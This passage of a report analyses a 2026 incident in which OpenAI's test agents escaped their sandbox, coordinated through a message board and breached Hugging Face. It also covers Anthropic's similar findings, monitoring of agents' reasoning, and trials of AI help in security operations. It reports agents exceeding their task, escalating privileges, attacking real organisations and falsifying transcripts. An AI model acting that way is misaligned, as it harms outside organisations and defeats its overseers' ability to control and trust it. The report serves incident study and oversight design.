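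Not knowing who the attacker was made little difference to how the responders contained the intrusion, because revoking credentials and rebuilding servers stops an escaped test as well as it stops a criminal. But a company that believes criminals have its data will prepare for extortion or a sale of that data, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. If Hugging Face had known the agents were OpenAI's, it could have asked OpenAI to shut them down, and could have obtained OpenAI's records instead of reconstructing events from the logs it had managed to retrieve.

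### Was the ordinary playbook enough?

SANS reports that when someone at the debrief asked whether the response was just the standard playbook run faster, the answer was mostly yes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly calls the attack's techniques mundane and recommends familiar defences such as short-lived credentials with few privileges. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

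Others think defenders now need AI analysis that they control themselves. An opinion piece in SC Media argues that a defensive model isn't much use in an incident if it refuses to process the evidence. Hugging Face's experience partly supports this. Its staff considered it impractical to reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand, and decoding the messages revealed secrets that the first search had missed.

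However, the reconstruction didn't stop the attack. Responders retrieved the agents' logs while they were already forcing the agents out, so most of the analysis must have come after containment. Hugging Face wrote that AI had let it "match the adversary's speed", but by then the adversary was gone or nearly gone. The company says the work would otherwise have taken days. If so, people could have done it, but customers would have learned later what the agents had reached.

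Ordinary security measures, such as paging someone on Saturday or correctly limiting the service account, would therefore probably have done more to stop the intrusion than any amount of analysis on Monday. AI was more valuable for working out what the agents had taken. That work matters less if a team is willing to replace things without knowing what was taken, but few companies can rebuild everything and change every password each time they find an intruder.

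AI also had a part in detection, but its value there is harder to judge. If the triage system did connect the signals over the weekend, it may have found a connection that a tired analyst would have missed, but better software would not have helped until somebody changed the paging rules. Researchers can't separate the effects of the software and the paging rules from one incident, so they have also run controlled tests of AI assistance.

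Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch models during an incident because, as Tech Trenches points out, it hosts models for a living, owns the necessary hardware and employs people who know how to use it. SANS warns that arranging such capacity can take most organisations weeks. It suggests that small teams rent access to a suitable model, which is cheaper than buying hardware, and get the arrangement approved in advance. They would still need to test that model on real attack records beforehand, since Hugging Face discovered the refusals only while investigating an intrusion.

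## OpenAI, May to July 2026: signs of its own agents' attack

Hugging Face's staff had a few days to notice the intrusion. OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, had about six weeks of earlier signs, but it did not stop its hacking tests for more than about two days in response to any of them.

The main source is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. It times many of the agents' actions to the minute, but it quotes no employee and rarely explains why anyone made a decision, so the responders' reasoning mostly has to be inferred.

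### Three signs before the attack

OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers, where they could fetch software packages only through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's own network. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, using Artifactory as a message board. On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to fetch pages from the internet, which OpenAI had not intended to allow.

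Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and caught agents accessing the internet without permission. The later attack on Hugging Face depended on both abilities. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom it told. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the test continue. But the first such decision in the report came a month later, and the team in May may never have faced that choice.

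The second sign came on Saturday 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which services are running. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before and created two accounts for themselves. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability, and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

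They had explained the alert correctly, but the explanation may have made it seem harmless. Some hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the test explained a port sweep that would be alarming anywhere else. It explained the message board less well, because OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Even someone who thought the message board was harmless had a reason to stop the test, since the scores would no longer show what each agent could do alone.

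Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and scripts that could run commands, and concluded that someone had gained administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw, reported it to the software's developer and switched to a rebuilt copy. The rebuild happened to erase the message board.

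The leaders of this response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. They therefore treated the problem as a flaw in a program and fixed it. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, as expected if the repair had worked. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC that night, agents reached the internet again by a different route, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board made of folder names.

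Leaders who had known about the board might have worried that agents who had shared one way out would look for another, a risk that patching a single flaw did not address.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, which was a natural question. Someone who already knows that OpenAI's agents were responsible can easily recognise ExploitGym in Hugging Face's first account, but OpenAI's response leaders apparently knew of no agent that had reached the internet since the repair.

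The tests kept running, and on Sunday 19 July agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual requests linked to Artifactory's credentials |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to that security tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a server that runs Artifactory |
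| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the test's problems |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The alert came shortly after 5 am in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI doesn't say when a person first read it.

At that point nobody had connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in someone's account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

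The match suggested a single intruder but didn't prove it, because some Hugging Face credentials had been exposed on the public internet, where two unconnected intruders could have found them. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. An attacker with no connection to OpenAI would have little reason to leave that name behind. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day.

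Each company had evidence that the other needed. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the network name. If Hugging Face found it before 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection in their first conversation.

### Which failures did speed cause?

Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Most of the failures happened long before that:

| Date | What failed | Time available |
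|---|---|---|
| Late May | Passing on what a team had seen | Six weeks before the breach |
| 27 June | Acting on a largely correct explanation | Two weeks before |
| 5 July | Interpreting the break-in, because the earlier knowledge hadn't reached the leaders | Six days before |
| 8–11 July | Detecting that agents were online again | Three days before |
| 17 July | Interpreting Hugging Face's disclosure | Two days before the break-in of 19 July |
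| 19 July | Acting before the agents gained more access | Five and a half hours after the alert |

The agents' speed can't explain the first three failures. Telling the response leaders about the message board would have taken a few minutes, and people had days or weeks to do it.

Between 8 and 11 July, the agents produced more text than OpenAI's staff could have read. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and some of their transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. OpenAI had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had decided before the agents started not to run it on these tests.

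*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. If the report is right, haste did contribute to the failure, but the haste came from OpenAI's release schedule.

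The agents' pace mattered most on 19 July, when they read the 956 secrets less than three hours after the alert. A response within the first hour would probably have prevented that. But even these events took hours, which is slow compared with Slammer or Knight's trading.

All three alerts OpenAI describes came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. The second alert came on the Independence Day weekend. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI doesn't discuss staffing.

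OpenAI's technical report says that some early signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, says "should have". Readers can't easily judge which is fairer, because OpenAI picked out these signs when it already knew the outcome. A laboratory that runs tens of thousands of agents probably sees a lot of odd behaviour, and OpenAI hasn't published how many similar observations came to nothing. This problem of hindsight is weaker for 27 June and 5 July, when responders had a security alert or a confirmed break-in to act on.

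### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack.

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. The agents divided up the work, and one with a large budget for its task handed out hundreds of assignments. When the attack on Hugging Face began to succeed, over 90% of the agents then active on the board joined in, many after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

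The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as solutions. They kept going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the codes, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

The investigators also found that the attack had largely died down before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI's report doesn't describe anyone stopping agents that night. Luck may have limited the damage as much as either company's response did.

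Agents falsified parts of some transcripts, so investigators can't treat a transcript as proof of what an agent did unless a record the agent couldn't alter confirms it.

The investigators also had to revise their own understanding. The name "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and they first thought it was a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one handing out assignments. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for steps of the intrusion. OpenAI then gave them a much broader set. To test how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts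 had gaps, so the set recorded only a bit over 90% of that activity.

Their investigation has several other limits:

- They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The signs in May, the break-in of 19 July, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were outside their remit. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings, but the independent investigators did not check the account of the missed signs.
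- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without their noting it.
- They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that the wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording, though they stand by their conclusions.
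- They had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

They had little choice about the last of these. Six days would not have been nearly enough to read the transcripts by hand.

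### Would the new monitoring have paged someone in time?

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible, because agents were on the internet more than three days before the breach, had a message board for two and a half of those days, and wrote openly about both. One agent that found the board reasoned, "We've found other agents!"

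The system wouldn't have needed to be especially accurate, either, because so many agents were doing the same thing. Suppose that it caught each agent on the board with a probability of only 10%. If its chances of catching each one were independent, the probability of missing all 53 agents who posted in the first three hours would be

$$0.9^{53} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The chances aren't really independent, since a monitor that doesn't recognise one agent's messages as a problem may overlook similar messages from the rest. But the calculation shows why many agents are easier to detect than one.

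OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so testing them on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one. False alarms are also hard to assess, because OpenAI hasn't said how often the system would have raised them during the tests. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, responders would get 200 false alerts. Checking them at half an hour each would take 100 hours, and staff would soon have a reason to ignore the alerts.

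OpenAI could have reduced the load by watching the hardest problems most closely. It found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and that these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have listed the unsolved problems in advance, although nobody then knew that they would matter.

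The two reports also differ over whether agents could mislead a monitor. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they did. This system mainly reads agents' reasoning, which these agents made little effort to disguise, but future agents might.

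Even a timely and accurate page would not have guaranteed that anyone stopped the tests. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the right agents, but the test continued. OpenAI's claim is about what its software would have detected, but preventing the breach would also have depended on how the people it paged responded. For that, OpenAI is relying on a new rule that responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

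### How other laboratories found their own cases

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, after seeing signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day they had found three intrusions into real organisations, the earliest from April. They notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two they managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

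The review of 141,006 test runs took only a day to find cases that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Nobody had looked for them because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, believed the environment had no internet connection. Anthropic had also told Claude this in its instructions, so Claude at first treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise.

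The model sometimes detected the error first. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in its reasoning but continued. Software that searched the transcripts for such remarks could have alerted Anthropic in April.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. No one at PyPI needed to know that an AI model had made it.

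Anthropic's first search also missed a case. The company had used AI agents to search the transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it had overlooked a set of tests that also had access. It found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Their transcripts showed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out about seven months earlier, in January 2026.

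Less is public about how other companies discovered intrusions by their own models. Axios reported in August that Meta had also disclosed an intrusion by one of its models during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Both disclosures came after OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised.

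Infosecurity Magazine reported that after finding the fourth case, Anthropic extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. The earlier search had missed the January intrusion because it relied on guessing which tests had internet access. The wider search didn't rely on this, but it could still have missed an intrusion that the search software didn't recognise.

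## Does AI help analysts understand an attack? The experiments

Attacks are so rare among the events on a computer network that even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 events are attacks, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless events. It raises about 105 alerts, and the chance that any one of them is an attack is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.99}{5 \times 0.99 + 9{,}995 \times 0.01} = \frac{4.95}{104.9} \approx 4.7\%.$$

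An analyst who closed all 105 alerts unread would be right 95% of the time but miss every attack. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% helps far more, leaving about 15 alerts, a third of them real. Axelsson therefore concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. The fallacy in the title is to forget how rare attacks are and expect most alerts from a "99% accurate" detector to be real.

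Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. The 99% in the title is one analyst's figure. They found that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", where a tool correctly detects what it was looking for but the cause is innocent. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java goes off constantly at a company that knowingly runs them. Other alarms came from badly written rules. One shop's tool reported a database attack whenever the shop sold a product called a "drop table", because those words also form a database command.

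A better detector could get rid of the furniture alarms, but dismissing the Java alarms requires knowledge of the company. One SOC investigated a surge of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told it about. An AI assistant without that information would have had the same problem.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million network alerts collected from one SOC over four years, or about 79,000 a day. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a SOC real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a real security problem in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify their answers correctly.

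That result is a reason to be careful with accuracy scores. An experienced analyst may recognise a harmless pattern without being able to describe it, which is enough to close an alert. But a colleague can't check such a judgment, and the team can't learn from it what an intruder is doing.

### Speed and accuracy with AI help

Companies that sell AI tools for SOCs ran or supported the largest controlled trials. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two that Microsoft ran and paid for between October 2023 and January 2024. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one in which fraudsters took over an email account. Everyone had Microsoft's ordinary security software, and a random half also had Security Copilot, an assistant based on a language model. Both groups answered multiple-choice questions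 about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) randomly assigned people with SOC or incident response experience to investigate two alerts with or without Dropzone AI, a tool that investigates alerts on its own. One alert concerned unauthorised access to files stored in Amazon's cloud, and the other a series of failed logins. The comparison group used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Dropzone's maker supported the study, but the Alliance says the company did not influence the content.

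| Trial | Participants | Speed with AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 147 | 23% faster | 7% higher |
| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 149 | 26% faster | 35% higher |
| Cloud Security Alliance, cloud storage alert | 148 | 45% faster | 22% higher |
| Cloud Security Alliance, failed login alert | The same 148 | 61% faster | 29% higher |

The Alliance's accuracy figures are uncertain. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the scores as 97% against 86% for the first alert and 85% against 81% for the second. Those are relative gains of only 13% and 5%, so the two accounts must use different measures of accuracy, though they agree about speed.

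Microsoft's questions about the facts of the incident came closest to testing whether people understood the attack. Professionals with Copilot scored 3.13 out of 5 on them, and those without it scored 3.15, although Edelman and colleagues estimate that Copilot users needed about a fifth less time for the same accuracy. Copilot improved professionals' accuracy mainly on the questions about scripts, where they scored 12% higher. Novices with Copilot scored higher on every set of questions. So Copilot helped professionals read unfamiliar code and work faster, but it didn't give them a more accurate picture of what had happened. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so a trial today might find a larger gain.

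The summaries are harder to interpret. Professionals with Copilot included an average of 6.95 of the 15 facts that experts considered important, compared with 4.67 for those without. But participants could paste in Copilot's summary, and the language model that graded their work didn't check for invented claims, so false claims wouldn't have lowered a summary's content score. Novices with Copilot included 10.6 of the facts, more than the professionals who had it, perhaps because the novices pasted in more of its text.

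*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic AI summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts and a model wrote together reduced the analysts' effort and were easier to read.

Users' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI helps. Microsoft's novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only 5 minutes longer. Many people in that group gave up early, so the true saving was probably more than 5 minutes. So it means little that 97% of the professionals wanted to use Copilot again, or that 94% of the Alliance's participants felt more positive about AI afterwards.

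### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Neither error can occur in a trial where the AI is always right, so users who accept its answers without checking will appear skilled.

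Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, planted errors on purpose. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. It reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious and decides whether each is malicious. The trial had 167 professional analysts, each of whom judged 25 real emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could read its reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. (The other 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, without knowing that an AI had sorted them.)

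The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the sample, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and gave them plausible reasons. A malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for instance, came with the reasons the agent had given for clearing a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one attack marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as an attack. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email:

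| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong with AI | Wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

When the agent called an attack harmless, about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with about 9 of the 52 who worked alone. This is strong evidence of automation bias, which occurred even though analysts had been told that 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong.

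Bono emphasises that analysts didn't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, and the groups did not differ significantly on false alarms. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so even a difference of 15 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate bias toward accepting those verdicts too.

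Following the agent also had benefits. In a queue of 25 emails, its correct "harmless" verdicts prevented about four false alarms per analyst, while its one wrong "harmless" verdict caused an extra 0.29 missed attacks. That is about 14 false alarms avoided for each extra attack missed. Bono's scoring penalized a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm, and on that basis the analysts were right to trust the agent. But if one missed email can let an intruder into the company, it may be worth accepting 14 false alarms to catch it.

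Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails that the agent flags, since they tend to agree with it about the rest. The product already works this way. The trial's best-known result, that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assumes that they review only flagged emails and that the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent is 80% accurate, which is close to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples, and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from the shorter queue rather than from the agent's verdicts and reasons.

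Analysts who review only the emails the agent flags miss some attacks they would otherwise have caught, because more than half of the analysts who saw the agent's wrong "harmless" verdict caught the attack anyway. Suppose that 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80. Analysts who review only those will confirm about 70. If they review everything, they will catch about 80, roughly as many as analysts without AI. After allowing for analysts' experience, Bono found no statistically significant difference between reviewing only the flagged emails and working without AI. With an agent this accurate, analysts who review only the flagged emails save time that they could spend on other threats, but they don't catch more attacks.

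### Explanations and time pressure

An explanation might help an analyst notice that the AI is wrong, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. Bono's trial can't distinguish these effects, because every analyst who saw a verdict could also read the reasons for it.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation. Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation, four in each style:

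- With a bar showing the AI's confidence, they were right 65% of the time.
- With two or three sentences of reasons, they were right 71% of the time. They were fastest in this style, but novices sometimes accepted the reasons uncritically.
- With a "what if" panel, which showed how the AI's answer would change if the evidence were different, they were right 78% of the time. They also found this the most demanding style.
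- With a confidence bar and reasons they could choose to open, they were right 82% of the time.

The results suggest that people do better when they have to explore an explanation than when they only read it. Everyone worked with AI and was given an explanation, so the results can't show that any of the styles is better than no explanation, or that AI helped at all. The sample is also small. Explanations that work in a simulation may not help in practice. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study of an explainable-AI tool in real use. Analysts seldom used the tool, and it didn't make them more accurate.

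According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Otherwise, they can increase it. An analyst can quickly check a claim that a link leads to the wrong website, but checking that 300 log entries show no sign of an intruder means reading most of them.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this also reduces over-reliance, though it can lead people to ignore good advice. Rajhans's participants needed only about 20 seconds per alert, so even if deciding first doubled that, an analyst would need 35 more minutes for the 105 alerts in the earlier example. The extra time would be much harder to accept during an attack, or in a SOC with tens of thousands of alerts a day.

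None of these trials varied the time pressure. Bono paid analysts, including those in the control group, between $35 and $85 depending on their speed and accuracy, so they all had some reason to hurry.

### What analysts ask a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what analysts asked GPT-4 when they chose the questions themselves, rather than having researchers choose them as in a trial. It covers 3,090 queries sent by 45 analysts at the security company eSentire between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the research.

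About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, usually asking what a command did. Another 22% asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% were about scripts and other code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

Singh and colleagues infer that analysts wanted evidence and preferred to make the decisions themselves. That fits Microsoft's trial, where professionals gained most on questions about scripts. But analysts could get a verdict without asking for one, because GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour. One explanation described a command as an attempt to log in without a password. GPT-4 also had no access to the company's systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it often lacked the evidence for a good verdict. Analysts may ask different questions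 of a model that can search the logs.

Use varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 used the model only lightly. One analyst stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped after it refused a request. Two others kept using it despite apparent errors. The researchers didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or led to better decisions, so the study doesn't show how much the model helped the analysts.

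### Solved cases and attacks in progress

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, reports that rigorous evidence on the costs and benefits of language models in SOCs is still limited. The trials also differ from a real attack in ways that probably affect the results.

Participants in the trials received a fixed set of evidence and a question chosen in advance. During an attack, the evidence changes while people are studying it, and much of the work is finding out which question to ask. Edelman and colleagues, whose tasks closely matched what Copilot could do, ask whether it would be as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out".

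The participants also didn't have to abandon an explanation that had once seemed right. Cloudflare's engineers had to abandon their suspicion of an attack, and Knight's staff had to abandon their belief that the new code was at fault. An AI that hadn't followed the team's earlier reasoning might provide the fresh view that often ends a fixation, but it might also accept a wrong assumption in the team's question. If an engineer asks which botnet is causing an outage that isn't an attack, an answer about botnets would make things worse. A trial could test this by giving people a plausible wrong explanation and measuring how long they kept it, with and without AI.

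When Hugging Face used a model to reconstruct the intrusion, most of the evidence was no longer changing, so its task was more like the ones in these experiments than like analyzing an attack in progress.

Cyber exercises let researchers study changing situations. Organisers attack a practice network while a team defends it, so the organisers know exactly what the attackers have done. *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator* (Sommestad and Hunstad, 2013) describes a similar experiment with attacks on five computer networks. It compared a detector working alone with an administrator who used the detector. This design tests how well a person can filter alarms, which is only part of understanding an attack.

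To measure the rest, organisers could freeze the exercise several times, as researchers do with flight simulators, and ask each defender which machines the attackers control, how they got in and what they will probably do next. They could then compare the answers with the attackers' log. Teams with and without AI would face the same attack, and in some runs the AI would be wrong about something important. The organisers could also see whether teams with AI were faster or slower to discover a wrong answer than teams without it, which a score for the final report would not show.

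## Stopping before understanding: market halts and pause rules for AI

AI assistance can help people explain an incident faster. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts an automated process when it crosses a set limit, lets people stop the process before they can explain the incident. Knight Capital had no such limit on its unwanted positions. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, so markets offer a long record of what happens when people stop a process they don't yet understand.

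### How US markets halt trading

The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, and US exchanges introduced market-wide halts a year later. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how they have struggled to choose the limits ever since. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. After the market reopened, prices fell to the next limit in 24 minutes, and trading stopped for the day. SEC staff later pointed out that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign of a shortage of buyers.

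The exchanges then raised the lowest limit for triggering a halt to 10%. In the flash crash of 2010, the Dow fell by a little over 9%, which was too little to trigger one, and the 10% halt didn't apply after 2:30 pm anyway. Only the five-second pause in E-mini futures interrupted the fall.

Regulators approved the present rules in 2012. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 pm.

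A separate rule, which the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* calls "Limit Up-Limit Down", covers individual shares. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is normally 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This rule would have prevented the sales of Accenture shares for a cent in 2010.

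### 1,278 halts in one morning

The price bands were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the bands triggered 1,278 halts. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the securities in the funds had not begun trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards against catastrophic selling. Suppose half of a fund's holdings have no current price, and a trader thinks they could be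 worth 10% more or less than before. The trader's estimate of the whole fund is then uncertain by 5% either way, which is a good reason to bid low or wait.

Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, as SEC chair Mary Jo White acknowledged in Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*. Pausing those funds gave traders time to think but didn't supply the missing prices. The delayed openings in New York can't fully explain the price swings, because a fund that holds only Nasdaq shares also swung violently. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) says that inconsistencies in when and how the exchanges responded made matters worse.

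A halt in one share affects people who are trading something else. A precaution that was sensible for one security made others harder to price, much as each firm's decision to stop trading in 2010 left fewer buyers for everyone.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide halt first operated in its present form at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It stopped trading four times in ten days, each time at the 7% limit:

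| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities. Futures trading stopped about a minute later because CME staff halted it manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

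The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices did swing less from second to second after trading resumed. But prices are usually most erratic just after the opening, and three of the halts came within six minutes of it, so prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway. The group's members were also the exchanges that run the halts, and its advisers came from large trading firms.

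*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger method, measuring the change around each halt against that in a comparison group. It found that prices swung more just after reopening and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. It concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, though on this evidence they did so less smoothly than the exchanges' account suggests.

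### Can a halt cause the fall it is meant to stop?

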